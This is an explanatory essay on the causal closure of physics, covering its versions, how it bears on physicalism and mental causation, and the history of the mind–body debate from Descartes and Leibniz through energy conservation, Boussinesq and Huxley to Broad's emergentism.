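# The causal closure of physics: what it claims, what supports it, and what follows for mind, free will and ethics

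## What causal closure claims and what it leaves open

Causal closure, also called the completeness of physics, is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A cause is sufficient if it is enough, given the laws of nature, to bring the event about. The principle applies to planets and chemical reactions as well as people, but most of the debate concerns people because the principle is the main premise in the best-known argument that minds are physical.

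When a thirsty person reaches for a glass of water, we would ordinarily say that the arm moved because the person felt thirsty and wanted a drink. A physiologist would say that muscle fibres in the arm contracted because of electrochemical activity in the nerves. That activity came from earlier activity in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, and that earlier activity had physical causes of its own. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, uses a similar example and holds that one could in principle explain the whole sequence without appeal to anything outside physics. If so, it is hard to see what the feeling of thirst contributed.

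Most subjects are not closed in this way, so physics is the exception if closure is true. A meteorite helped to kill off the dinosaurs, so biological events can have non-biological causes. Burning carbon fuels is not a meteorological event, but it warms the climate. Mental events can also have non-mental causes, as when sitting on a thumbtack causes pain or a loud noise interrupts a train of thought.

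### Versions of the principle

The loosest version is that every physical event has some physical cause. Montero (2003), in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, finds this too strong because some physical events, perhaps including the big bang, may have no cause. She also finds it too weak because a partial physical cause would satisfy it. For example, if an arm movement required both activity in the motor cortex and a contribution from an immaterial soul, it would still have a physical cause.

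The standard version therefore says that any event that has a sufficient cause must have a sufficient physical cause. Papineau adds the word "immediate" to rule out physical causes that work through something non-physical. Suppose that the brain acted on a soul and the soul then acted on the arm. The brain activity would be sufficient for the movement, but only through the soul, and a physical world that depended on non-physical links like this would not be closed in any useful sense. Specifying times has much the same effect. *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure* words the principle so that an event must have a sufficient physical cause at each moment when it has a sufficient cause of any sort. In the soul example, that condition would fail at the moment when only the soul's activity was sufficient for the movement.

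The standard version still allows for non-physical causes and effects. Thirst could be non-physical and still help to move the arm, as long as the brain activity was also enough by itself to move it. Physical events could also have non-physical effects. In Montero's example, a punch in the gut puts a soul in pain.

Stronger versions remove these possibilities. On what Montero calls strong causal closure, physical effects have only physical causes, so a non-physical thirst could not contribute even as a redundant cause. A two-way version, which she finds in Jaegwon Kim's work, rules out causation between the physical and the non-physical in either direction, so nothing physical could cause a soul's pain. These versions are poor starting points for an argument against dualism because they already assume most of what a dualist denies, and Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, advises against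 starting from them. Because so many principles go by the same name, Lowe (2000), in *Causal closure principles and emergentism*, treats "the causal closure argument" as a family of arguments.

Quantum mechanics calls for a further change. On the usual understanding, no prior state of affairs settles when a radioactive atom will decay, so the decay has no sufficient cause and the standard version does not apply to it. If much of the physical world works like that, the principle is true of those events only because it requires nothing of them. The usual repair is to count a cause as sufficient if it determines either the effect or the chances of the possible effects. Suppose that the physical state of a nerve cell and its surroundings gives the cell a one-in-two chance of firing. A non-physical thirst that raised the chance to nine in ten would falsify this version of closure. The Stanford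 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) uses this point to argue that quantum randomness does not allow a non-physical mind to influence physical events. A cause that makes a real difference must presumably change the chances, which physical circumstances have already fixed.

*Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) objects that fixing the probability of an outcome does not exclude a further cause of the particular outcome that occurs, and that anyone who assumes the outcomes are merely random is presupposing closure rather than deriving it from physics. The objection is fair as far as it goes. If physics gives a nerve cell an even chance of firing, a mind could choose each outcome half the time without changing the statistics. But such a mind would have little influence worth having. If thirst makes firing more likely, cells in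 that physical state will fire more than half the time when thirst is present, so the physical state did not fix the chance after all. Otherwise, thirst does little to explain why thirsty people reach for water.

The chance version also shows that closure is different from determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If atoms decay at random and physical causes fix the odds, physics is closed but more than one future is possible. A world can also be deterministic without being closed. Papineau points out that the conservation of energy, as nineteenth-century physicists understood it, left room for special mental forces so long as strict laws governed them. If such forces existed and were non-physical, thirst might move the arm with perfect regularity. The past and the laws would then allow only one future, but physics would not be closed. Some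 arguments combine the two claims for convenience. Loewer (2001), in *From Physics to Physicalism*, starts from the premise that the complete physical state at one time, together with the laws of physics, entails the physical state at any other time. He adds that an indeterministic version of his argument would be messier but not difficult.

### Closure and physicalism

Physicalism is the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, so that nothing exists over and above the physical. Closure is a narrower claim about the causes of physical events, and it could be true even if non-physical things exist. Spurrett (2001), in *What Physical Properties Are*, notes that a complete physics would leave open whether anything else exists and, if so, whether it is identical to physical things, depends on them, or merely accompanies them without effect.

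That last possibility is epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause mental events but mental events cause no physical events. On this view, the state of the body and brain produces the feeling of thirst, the brain moves the arm, and the feeling is a by-product. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, so closure holds, but physicalism is false because the feeling is something additional to the physical events. Frank Jackson defended a view of this kind in 1982, though he later gave it up, and David Chalmers argued for one in 1996. Parallelism, a version of which Leibniz held, also satisfies closure. It holds that mind and body stay coordinated without either acting on the other.

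If the number seven exists, it presumably has no physical effects, so closure gives no reason to think that it is physical or that it is unreal. Papineau puts facts about possibility and necessity in the same class and, more arguably, moral facts. Someone may doubt that such things exist for other reasons, for instance that nobody could come to know about them, but those reasons don't depend on closure.

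So closure does not entail physicalism. Bennett thinks physicalism arguably entails closure, although some physicalists reject closure.

Philosophers usually explain "fix" in terms of supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) borrows David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. Two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in how symmetrical or cluttered they are. If physicalism is true, facts about thirst, money and courts of law supervene on physical facts in the same way.

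Physicalists disagree about how closely mental properties are related to physical ones. According to the identity theory, each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state. Thirst, for example, might be a certain pattern of brain activity. The main difficulty for this theory is multiple realisation, since different physical arrangements can apparently produce the same mental property. A human being and an intelligent android, for instance, could both think about the square root of two. Non-reductive physicalists conclude that mental properties depend wholly on physical properties without being identical to them.

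That can sound like dualism, but Bennett distinguishes the two. Property dualists also deny that mental and physical properties are identical, and they add that only a special law of nature connects them. Without that law, the same brain activity could occur with no feeling of thirst. For a physicalist there is no such law, because the brain activity is enough for the thirst. Substance dualists go further than property dualists and hold that the mind is a separate thing, a soul.

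The slogan that the physical facts fix all the facts needs a qualification. If physicalism meant that every physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in all respects, it would rule out the possibility of a world that matches ours particle for particle but also contains "epiphenomenal ectoplasm", pure experience that interacts with nothing. Physicalists want to claim only that our own world contains no ectoplasm. Loewer gives a related example, the statement "There are no spirits". A complete description of the particles, forces and laws does not entail this statement, because the description would also be true in a world with spirits.

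Jackson's repair uses the idea of a minimal physical duplicate, a world that copies all the physical facts and laws of ours and adds nothing else. Physicalism is true if every such duplicate is a duplicate of our world in all respects. The word "minimal" in effect supplies the clause "and nothing else exists". Loewer finds that clause hard to state in purely physical and mathematical terms. He prefers to restrict the claim to facts that additions to the world could not undo, such as the fact that John is in pain. Chalmers has proposed a similar restriction.

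The choice between these repairs matters in at least one odd case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism*. In this case, a brain state brings pain with it only if a further non-physical property, a "blocker", is absent. A world that copies only our physical facts contains no blockers, so our world passes Jackson's test even though the tie between brain state and pain looks too loose for physicalism. Chalmers's version avoids the problem because it also covers worlds that contain blockers. Causal closure doesn't help with any of this, because ectoplasm that has no effects doesn't change what causes physical events.

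### What counts as physical

Closure and physicalism both depend on the meaning of the word "physical", which is hard to define. In 1980, in comments on a book by Nelson Goodman, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel asked physicalists which physics they had in mind. Eighteenth-century physics included a "caloric fluid" that nobody now believes in, and today's physics will no doubt change too.

This problem is known as Hempel's dilemma. If "physical" means whatever present physics recognises, closure is probably false, because present physics is incomplete. A particle discovered next week would count as non-physical, so its effects on other particles would have a non-physical cause. If "physical" means whatever a finished physics will recognise, nobody knows what closure amounts to, and the finished theory might include minds. If future researchers found that thirst exerts a force of its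 own, they might add that force to physics, and closure would remain true by definition. Spurrett quotes Noam Chomsky's observation that the notion of physical explanation has been extended in this way before, to include gravitation and massless particles. According to *Closure as a Stance*, the dilemma is a far greater challenge to closure than to the definition of physicalism.

One common answer is to define the physical as the non-mental. Papineau suggests "neither essentially mental nor biological", and Montero prefers "fundamentally nonmental", which covers anything that has no mental ingredient at its most basic level. Closure is then the claim that every non-mental effect that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient non-mental cause. This claim doesn't require a list of particles, and discovering a new particle wouldn't threaten it unless that particle were mental.

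Montero points out that the success of physics, which people often cite in support of closure, does not establish closure on this definition. A complete and successful physics might include a basic mental property, and closure would then be false. A defender therefore needs evidence that there are no mental forces in particular. Papineau also excludes the biological, because vitalists believed in an *élan vital*, a life force that would be neither mental nor physical. The words "essentially" and "fundamentally" are needed because, if the identity theory is true, some brain activity is mental, and a definition that excluded everything mental would make that activity non-physical.

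The other common answer defines the physical by the terms of physics, with some restriction to avoid Hempel's dilemma. J. J. C. Smart, an early identity theorist, accepted that physics is unfinished but saw no reason to expect changes that would matter for understanding the brain. Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, argues similarly that mental processes fall safely within the range of conditions that present physics describes well. Papineau's looser version counts things as physical if they are of the same general kind as those physics now recognises, meaning that they are present throughout space and time and open to simple mathematical description. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, proposes a form of physicalism on which today's special sciences, such as biology and psychology,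 supervene on both current and future physics.

Another response to Hempel's dilemma is to reject the choice it offers. Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, considers impetus, the power that medieval physicists thought a thrower gives to a stone. Nothing has impetus, so neither present physics nor a true final physics will mention it, but it would have been a physical property if it had existed. Stoljar concludes that "physical" does not mean "included in a current or ideal theory". This removes the dilemma in its usual form but does not explain what makes a theory a physical one.

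The first answer is probably good enough for the question about thirst, though it would be less useful in a dispute about chemistry. The question about thirst is whether the mind is a basic ingredient of the world, and a definition that excludes basic minds lets dualists and physicalists disagree about something definite.

*Hylomorphism and the Causal Closure of the Physical* (Pinheiro da Silva, 2026) distinguishes two principles that are often treated as one. On the strict principle, the smallest constituents of matter and their interactions completely determine every physical effect. The weaker principle, which the paper defends, excludes only non-physical forces, so it allows the structure of a larger system to narrow down which of several microscopically possible outcomes occurs. A person can therefore accept that nothing non-physical moves the arm and still deny that particle interactions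 are the whole explanation.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Closure matters to the philosophy of mind because it conflicts with three other claims that many people find plausible:

1. Mental events are not physical events.
2. Mental events have physical effects.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. The physical effects of mental events are not routinely overdetermined.

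An effect is overdetermined when it has two separate causes, each sufficient by itself. Papineau's example is a man who is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment, when either alone would have killed him. If the first three claims are true, the arm's movement in the glass of water example is also overdetermined. Thirst moves the arm (the second claim), some physical cause is also enough to move it (the third), and these are two separate causes (the first). The same holds whenever anyone acts on a thought or a feeling, so overdetermination would be routine and the fourth claim would be false.

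The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* takes an older version of the puzzle from Keith Campbell. It consists of four conflicting claims: the body is material, the mind is spiritual, the two interact, and spirit and matter do not interact. The last is a general claim about what spirit and matter can do. Closure replaces it with a claim about what kind of causes physical events have, and we can look for evidence for that.

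Dropping the first claim leads to physicalism. The identity theory does this most simply, by holding that the thirst is the brain activity, so there was only one cause. Non-reductive physicalists have a harder task, because they agree that the mental property and the physical property are distinct. Bennett shows that they can resist the argument by rejecting a further assumption, without which the four claims don't conflict. This assumption, which she calls Exclusion, is that an effect with more than one sufficient cause must be overdetermined. She argues that Exclusion fails if the thirst depends on the brain activity so closely that it is nothing additional, because the two are then unlike the bullet and the lightning. Recent work still uses the puzzle and states this assumption explicitly, as in Bennett (2024), in *Emergence Exclusion and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, and in Weslake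 (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, who frames the puzzle in terms of causal explanation.

Dropping the second claim, that mental events have physical effects, leads to epiphenomenalism, or to parallelism if one also denies that the body affects the mind. The argument from closure to physicalism therefore applies only to mental events that have physical effects.

A few dualists drop the fourth claim and accept routine overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) cites Eugene Mills, who in 1996 defended this as the dualist's most plausible option. On this view, the arm would still have moved if either the thirst or the brain activity had occurred without the other. Critics reply that a bullet and a bolt of lightning coincide by rare accident, whereas this view requires two independent causes to coincide every time anyone acts. Papineau thinks some mechanism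 would have to keep the two causes together, and he sees no plausible candidate.

Dropping the third claim, closure itself, leads to interactionism, the form of dualism on which non-physical minds or mental properties change what happens in the physical world. Descartes held this view about souls. Believers in strong emergence hold a similar view about properties. They think that when matter reaches a certain complexity, new powers appear that do not follow from the physical laws of the parts, and that these powers then act on the parts. Bennett grants that dualists can reject closure without contradicting themselves. Whether their position is plausible depends on the evidence for closure, which has changed a good deal since Descartes.

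## Minds, forces and energy, 1640 to 1900

### Elisabeth's question

René Descartes, the best-known interactionist, held that the body takes up space and cannot think, while the soul thinks and takes up no space. In May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him in a letter how such a soul could move a body. Their letters are available in English as the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017).

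Elisabeth argued that a body's motion depends on how hard something pushes it, on the manner of the push, and on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. A push requires contact, and only something that takes up space has a surface or a shape. A soul without size cannot touch anything, so it apparently cannot push the "spirits", the fine matter that physiologists of the time thought flowed through the nerves and worked the muscles.

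Her premise about contact came close to Descartes's own physics, which explained weight, heat and magnetism by the shapes and collisions of particles. Garber, in *Descartes' Physics*, sets out an early law from Descartes's *The World*, that each part of matter stays in the same state until a collision with other matter forces it to change. If that law has no exceptions, it covers the matter in the nerves, and thirst could move an arm only by being a piece of matter that collides with other pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the contact physics of the early seventeenth century as ruling out every cause of physical effects except colliding particles. Descartes worded the law more loosely in the *Principles of Philosophy* of 1644, where a thing keeps its state unless "external causes" change it, and a soul might be one of those causes.

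Descartes replied that Elisabeth was applying the wrong idea. People have a few basic notions, he wrote, including extension for bodies, thought for souls, and a separate notion of the union of the two. Anyone who pictures the soul moving the body as one body pushing another confuses these notions. He compared the soul's action on the body to weight as philosophers in the medieval tradition understood it, a real quality distinct from the rock it carries downwards. Nobody imagined this quality pressing on the rock with a surface. Descartes thought this theory of weight was false, but he suggested that people found it easy to understand because they had borrowed a notion that properly belongs to the soul's power over the body.

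Elisabeth did not see how a false theory could help. If weight works by a material mechanism, as Descartes promised to show, then it is no longer an example of something immaterial moving a body, which strengthens her objection. She wrote that she would find it easier to grant that the soul has matter and extension than to grant that something immaterial could move a body. She was also puzzled that vapours in the body could take away the soul's power to reason, if the soul can exist by itself and has nothing in common with the body. Descartes answered that people learn about the union of soul and body from ordinary life and conversation, not from metaphysics. He added that the mind cannot clearly conceive of soul and body as two things and as one thing at the same time.

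In this answer Descartes more or less gives up on explaining the union. His view can survive that, because Elisabeth's objection assumes that only contact can set a body moving, and physicists soon abandoned that assumption. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had another objection, which does not depend on contact.

### Leibniz on the direction of motion

Descartes believed that God keeps the total quantity of motion in the world constant. Descartes measured this quantity as size times speed, so a body that is twice as large as another and moves half as fast has the same quantity of motion. Direction does not affect the quantity. As Garber explains, a body that rebounds without losing speed has as much motion as before. This seems to allow the soul to steer particles in the brain without changing the total.

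Leibniz attributed this view to Descartes and argued, from the 1690s onwards, that newer physics had refuted it. The newer physics recognised momentum, which is mass times velocity and therefore has a direction. Suppose that a body of mass 2 is moving east at a speed of 3, and the soul turns it through a right angle so that it moves north at the same speed. Mass times speed is 6 before the turn and 6 after it, so Descartes's total stays the same. But the momentum has gone from 6 eastwards to 6 northwards. The body has lost 6 in one direction and gained 6 in the other, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the size of the change:

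√(6² + 6²) = √72 ≈ 8.5

When a ball turns because it hits a wall, the momentum of the wall and the earth behind it changes by an equal and opposite amount, so the total stays the same. A soul has no mass and cannot recoil, so if it turned the ball, nothing would balance the momentum change of 8.5.

Leibniz also rejected mass times speed as the measure of what nature preserves. He proposed mass times the square of the speed, which he called *vis viva*, or living force, an ancestor of the modern idea of energy. One of his reasons, which Garber mentions, was that Descartes's rule would make a perpetual motion machine possible. Suppose a body of mass 4 and speed 1 passes all its motion to a body of mass 1. The second body must then move at speed 4 under Descartes's rule. The height a body can climb grows with the square of its speed, so the second body can climb sixteen times as high as the first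 could. It has a quarter of the weight, so the exchange would quadruple the lifting power without any input.

In the example of the turned body, the turn leaves the living force at 18. Leibniz's law of living force therefore rules out the soul speeding matter up or slowing it down, but only his law about direction rules out steering. Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, quotes the passage of the *Theodicy* in which Leibniz combined the two laws and wrote that the soul could not act physically on the body without "a complete derangement of the laws of Nature".

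Scholars disagree about whether Descartes ever held the view under attack, that the soul only redirects existing motion. Archer and Ragland describe two ways of reconciling his belief in a constant quantity of motion with his belief that the soul moves the body. Leibniz attributes the redirection view to him, while Garber argues that Descartes meant the conservation principle to cover only inanimate bodies. Pitts finds that Descartes apparently never stated the redirection view, and cites Garber's impression that Descartes was not much concerned with reconciling the two beliefs. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* notes that Peter McLaughlin defended Leibniz's reading in 1993. Cook finds the redirection view in many of Descartes's followers, so the objection applies to them even if it doesn't apply to Descartes. If Garber is right, Descartes escapes the objection by allowing the laws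 of matter to have exceptions inside human bodies. His physics is then not closed, but interactionists reject closure anyway.

Leibniz argued that physical mechanisms could not explain perception. He asked his readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A person walking around inside it would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. He therefore kept the soul, but he denied that it influences the body. In his version of parallelism, called pre-established harmony, God created souls and bodies so that each follows its own laws and the two always agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* gives the example of a foot that moves when its owner decides to move it. For Leibniz, an earlier state of the body caused the movement, and an earlier state of the soul caused the decision. Likewise, in his view, stubbing a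 toe does not cause the pain that follows.

On this view the physical world would run exactly the same without minds. Critics objected that mental life would also be the same without a physical world, which makes it hard to see why God, who on Leibniz's view does nothing without a sufficient reason, created one.

### Newtonian forces

Isaac Newton's physics removed the assumption behind Elisabeth's question. His second law relates the force on a body to the change in its motion, but does not specify which forces exist or require them to act by contact. Gravity, as Newton described it, pulls the moon towards the earth across empty space, so other forces could also act without contact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early Newtonians recognised mental and vital forces alongside magnetic, chemical, cohesive and gravitational ones. Nothing in the basic laws required these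 forces to follow a pattern, so a mental force could arise spontaneously whenever someone made a decision.

Pitts quotes a draft of the *Opticks* in which Newton argued that the motion in the world is always decreasing and that "active principles" must replenish it. Newton included "the power of life and Will by which animals move their bodies" among these principles. He crossed the words out, but Pitts reports that he often expressed similar views elsewhere.

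This left Leibniz's objection about momentum. Under Newton's third law, a body that is pushed pushes back equally hard, and the conservation of momentum follows from this. It is hard to say what it would mean for an arm to push back on a mind. Pitts infers that a consistent Newtonian should have accepted that minds change the total momentum. He draws a similar inference about Leonhard Euler, the leading mathematical physicist of the mid-eighteenth century, who firmly believed in mind-body interaction and campaigned against pre-established harmony. Pitts has not found a passage in which either man discusses Leibniz's objection directly, so the inference rests on their other commitments. It is reasonable in Euler's case, because he opposed pre-established harmony for years and can hardly have missed a popular argument for it from his own subject.

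The conservation of living force worried them even less, because ordinary collisions seemed to refute it. If two equal lumps of soft clay meet head-on at the same speed, both stop. Their momenta were equal and opposite, so the total momentum is zero both before and after, but all the living force has apparently vanished. Newton and Euler both concluded that nature does not preserve living force in general, so a mind that added some would not be unusual in changing the total.

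Pre-established harmony prevailed in Germany for some time, but interactionism regained support even there during the eighteenth century. If the physical is defined as the non-mental, the physics of this period was plainly not closed, and the best available science gave no reason to think it should be.

### The conservation of energy

One possible solution to the puzzle of the clay was that the motion survived as heat, the invisible movement of tiny particles, but eighteenth-century physicists could not yet test this. Count Rumford found that boring cannon produced heat by friction, and Humphry Davy melted ice by rubbing. In the 1840s James Joule stirred water with a paddle wheel, measured how much mechanical work it took to produce a given amount of heat, and found that work and heat exchange at a fixed rate.

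Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physician and physiologist, published the general principle in 1847 in a pamphlet called *On the Conservation of Force*. In modern terms, the sum of kinetic energy (due to motion) and potential energy (due to position) in a closed system stays constant. A stone thrown upwards loses kinetic energy and gains the same amount of potential energy as it rises, and the reverse happens as it falls. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* credits Helmholtz with the first fully general mathematical statement of the principle.

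Helmholtz came to the subject partly because he opposed the vitalists and their idea of a life force. He argued that such a force would make perpetual motion possible. The vitalist Hans Driesch later retold this argument with two examples. In one, the life force briefly suspends the gravity of a heavy body. Someone could then raise the body to any height without effort, and once its gravity returned, it could do work on the way down. A 10-kilogram body raised 10 metres would yield about 980 joules each time. In the other example, the life force suspends the chemical attraction between carbon and oxygen. Carbonic acid, as chemists then called carbon dioxide, would split into carbon and oxygen without using any energy, and the carbon could burn again.

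Both examples depend on a force that comes and goes independently of physical conditions. A life force or mental force that behaved more regularly would not allow such a machine. Thirst, for example, could be supposed to exert a force on certain particles in the brain, with a strength that depends only on where those particles are. When the particles move against the force, they lose kinetic energy and store potential energy, as if they were compressing a spring. When they move back, they regain exactly the kinetic energy they lost. Total energy stays constant, even though the force is mental and the physics of lifeless matter contains nothing like it.

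The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a force must obey strict laws, because a spontaneous one could increase the total energy. Many people in the late nineteenth century believed in such lawful forces, and the phrase "nervous energy" comes from their idea that mental processes store up energy and release it in action. This compromise ruled out the kind of freedom that many defenders of the soul wanted, since a force that must always act in the same way in the same conditions leaves no room for arbitrary choice. Helmholtz drew that conclusion about forces in living bodies in an 1861 lecture, although he still believed in free will and thought science could not make sense of it.

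The claim about strict laws needs one qualification. A force at right angles to a particle's motion turns the particle without changing its speed, so it neither adds nor removes energy. A mind could exert such a force, however irregularly, without changing the total energy. The obstacle is the conservation of momentum, as in the example of the turned body.

Emil du Bois-Reymond, another Berlin-trained physiologist, drew a harsher conclusion than Helmholtz in a famous lecture of 1872. He argued that a mind could affect the physical world only by exerting a force, which would change the amount of energy. He concluded that mental processes lie outside the law of causation and that science cannot understand them.

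Pitts thinks that such arguments beg the question. On the modern account, conservation follows from symmetries in the laws of nature and holds only where nothing from outside disturbs them, so a dualist who believes in outside influences has no reason to accept it. In the nineteenth century, however, people on both sides treated energy conservation as an experimental discovery, and experimenters could ask whether it held inside a living person.

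### Weighing a person's energy

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1879 that nobody had yet accounted for every foot-pound of work done by an animal. He added that physiologists trusted the conservation of energy so much that they would disbelieve an experiment that showed a large discrepancy. The American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleague Francis Benedict came close to a full account around 1900, at Wesleyan University.

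Atwater had developed the apparatus in the 1890s with the physicist Edward Rosa. It was a sealed metal chamber a little over 2 metres long, about 1.2 metres wide and 1.9 metres high, furnished with a folding bed, a table and a chair. A volunteer usually lived in it for three or four days. In some experiments he rested, and in others he spent much of the day pedalling a stationary bicycle that measured his work. Cold water running through pipes inside the chamber carried off his heat, which the experimenters calculated from the water's flow and rise in temperature. They kept the inner and outer walls at matching temperatures to prevent heat from leaking through, and they analysed the air that entered and left.

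Atwater and Benedict burned samples of the volunteer's food and excreta to measure the energy in each. From the gases and nitrogen he gave off, they calculated how much fat and protein his body had gained or lost. If the body conserves energy, the energy in the food minus the energy in the excreta, corrected for those gains and losses, should equal the heat his body released plus the work it did.

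A resting man gave off roughly 2,300 kilocalories a day, and hard cycling could double that. In individual experiments the two sides of the energy balance sometimes differed by 1 or 2 per cent, but over the whole series they agreed to within a few tenths of one per cent.

This is good evidence against any vital or mental force that supplies a noticeable share of the body's energy, but much weaker evidence against a small one. A tenth of one per cent of 2,300 kilocalories is about 9,600 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight nearly a kilometre. A single nerve impulse uses far less than a millionth of a joule, so a mind could have set off billions of impulses a day without affecting the results noticeably. The experiment also could not detect a lawful mental force that stored energy and gave it back, because the total energy would still balance.

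### Guidance without energy

Several physicists and mathematicians had already seen how little energy a mind might need. In a letter of 1862 Maxwell argued that the soul cannot supply the energy that moves the body, since it would then run down like a watch spring. Food supplies that energy. He compared the soul to a man who pulls a trigger without supplying the bullet's energy, and to a railway worker who switches the points without pushing the train. In an essay of 1873 he compared it to the steersman of a ship. The physicist Balfour Stewart used the example of a rifle, and the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot that of a sailor who sets the sails and lets the wind move the ship.

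The comparison requires a body full of unstable points, where a tiny push can greatly change the outcome, as with a ball balanced on a ridge. Maxwell thought that living things had many such points, and that the influences at work there might be too small for any finite being to take account of. But even pulling a trigger takes some energy, and if the soul supplies it, the total energy changes. As Pitts observes, this position agrees with the evidence for conservation, which is never perfect, but not with strict conservation.

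The French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq tried to show that a mind could influence matter without exerting any force. He presented a memoir to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1877. *The Boussinesq Debate* (2015) describes it as an attempt to reconcile his religious and philosophical views with science. He pointed out that some equations of motion have more than one solution for the same starting conditions, in which case they do not determine what the system will do next.

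The philosopher of physics John Norton described a simple case of the same kind in 2003. A particle sits at rest on the exact top of a frictionless dome. The shape of the dome is such that, at a distance r from the top measured along the surface, the particle accelerates away at a rate equal to the square root of r:

d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is that r stays at zero and the particle sits there for ever. Another is that it sits there until some moment T and then slides off, with

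r = (t − T)⁴/144 for every time t after T.

Differentiating this expression twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is also the square root of the expression, so the equation holds for any value of T. The particle can slide off in any direction. At time T the acceleration is zero, so nothing has to push the particle to start it moving. Energy stays constant because the particle gains speed only by losing height.

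Boussinesq proposed that a "directive principle", which could be free will or a vital principle, decides what happens at points like this. It would exert no force and break no law, because the laws leave the outcome open. Maxwell was interested, and explained in an 1879 letter to the scientist Francis Galton, partly reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Letter to Galton*, that a system in such a state can either continue on its path or leave it. He thought this much better than suggesting that the laws of nature are slightly loose. He also saw the main difficulty, which is that the particle must be exactly at the top and exactly at rest. Any departure from these values restores a single solution, and the chance that a real system will have them is infinitely small.

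Boussinesq suggested that living bodies maintain the special conditions. He also argued that there is no distinction in nature between a value of exactly zero and one that is close enough. This second reply removes his advantage over Maxwell, because if a tiny force counts as no force, Maxwell's trigger was already good enough. Quantum mechanics later added another difficulty, since it does not allow a particle to be precisely at a point and precisely at rest.

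The proposal still matters because it shows that closure does not follow from conservation alone. In Boussinesq's world, energy stays constant and matter always obeys its equations. Yet when the will makes the particle slide, the slide has a sufficient cause but no sufficient physical cause, so closure is false. An argument from conservation laws to closure therefore needs a further premise, that physical laws and physical conditions together always determine the outcome or at least its chances. Boussinesq and Cournot still believed that living bodies obey deterministic laws of physiology, and denied only that those laws reduce to physics.

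### Huxley's automata

Unlike Maxwell and Boussinesq, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued that animals' consciousness has no effect on what they do. He made this argument in "On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History", an 1874 lecture to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Belfast. Huxley agreed with Descartes that animals are machines, but thought they were much more likely to be conscious than not.

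Much of Huxley's evidence came from frogs. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord off from its brain and puts acid on its skin, the frog still wipes the acid away with its leg. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain sits still if left alone, but it swims when dropped in water and shifts its feet to keep its balance on a slowly tilting hand. Huxley also described a French sergeant with a head wound from the war of 1870. The man sometimes entered a state in which he walked about, ate and smoked, but did not react to pins or electric shocks.

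Huxley inferred that the nervous system can produce complicated and apparently purposeful behaviour without consciousness. He compared consciousness in animals to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine operates but which does nothing to move the train. He then extended the view to humans. On his account, a brain state causes an arm to rise, and the feeling of wanting to raise it is a sign of that state in consciousness, not a cause of the movement. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. Huxley did not think it made people unfree, since they could still do as they liked.

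Paul Churchland, in a passage that Pitts quotes, says that the difficulty over energy and momentum drove Huxley to this view. Huxley's lecture, however, relies mostly on evidence from reflexes and brain injuries, which is not enough to establish his conclusion. If an injured frog wipes acid off its skin without feeling it, then wiping does not require the feeling, but the feeling could still affect what an uninjured frog does. William James objected in 1879 that it would be strange for evolution to have produced useless feelings.

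Huxley's evidence from frogs and Atwater's measurements in his chamber also did not rule out the lawful mental force. Nobody in 1900 could follow the chemistry and electricity of a nerve cell closely enough to say whether ordinary physical forces accounted for everything that happened in it.

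## From emergent forces to physicalism, 1900 to 1980

### Broad and the emergentists

In the early twentieth century, a group of British philosophers and scientists argued that even a complete account of the chemistry of a nerve cell's parts might not explain what the cell does. Philosophers now call them the British emergentists. They believed in a form of strong emergence, in which complex matter has new powers that its parts don't give it. The tradition goes back to John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843), and its term "emergent" comes from George Henry Lewes, who used it in 1875. The fullest statement of the view is C. D. Broad's *The mind and its place in nature* (1925).

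Broad began by arguing that to predict how a whole will behave, one must know how each part behaves by itself and the law by which those behaviours combine. Knowledge of the parts does not supply that law. Two taps that each deliver 10 litres a minute on their own may deliver less than 20 together if they share a pipe. In mechanics, physicists had found one simple rule of combination. A velocity of 3 miles an hour combined with one of 4 miles an hour at right angles to it gives √(3² + 4²) = 5 miles an hour. The same rule works for every mechanical system anyone has tested, so a person who has never seen a clock can work out how it will run from a description of its parts.

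Broad thought that chemistry had no such rule. The law that connects the properties of silver chloride with those of silver and chlorine was, so far as anyone knew, "unique and ultimate". Chemists could discover it only by examining silver chloride itself, not by studying other compounds of silver and of chlorine. Similarly, the behaviour of living bodies might not follow from any law that chemists could find by studying the same compounds outside living things. Broad called this view emergent vitalism and distinguished it from Hans Driesch's vitalism, which adds an extra ingredient to the body. In Broad's view, any body with the same compounds in the same arrangement as a living one would also be alive.

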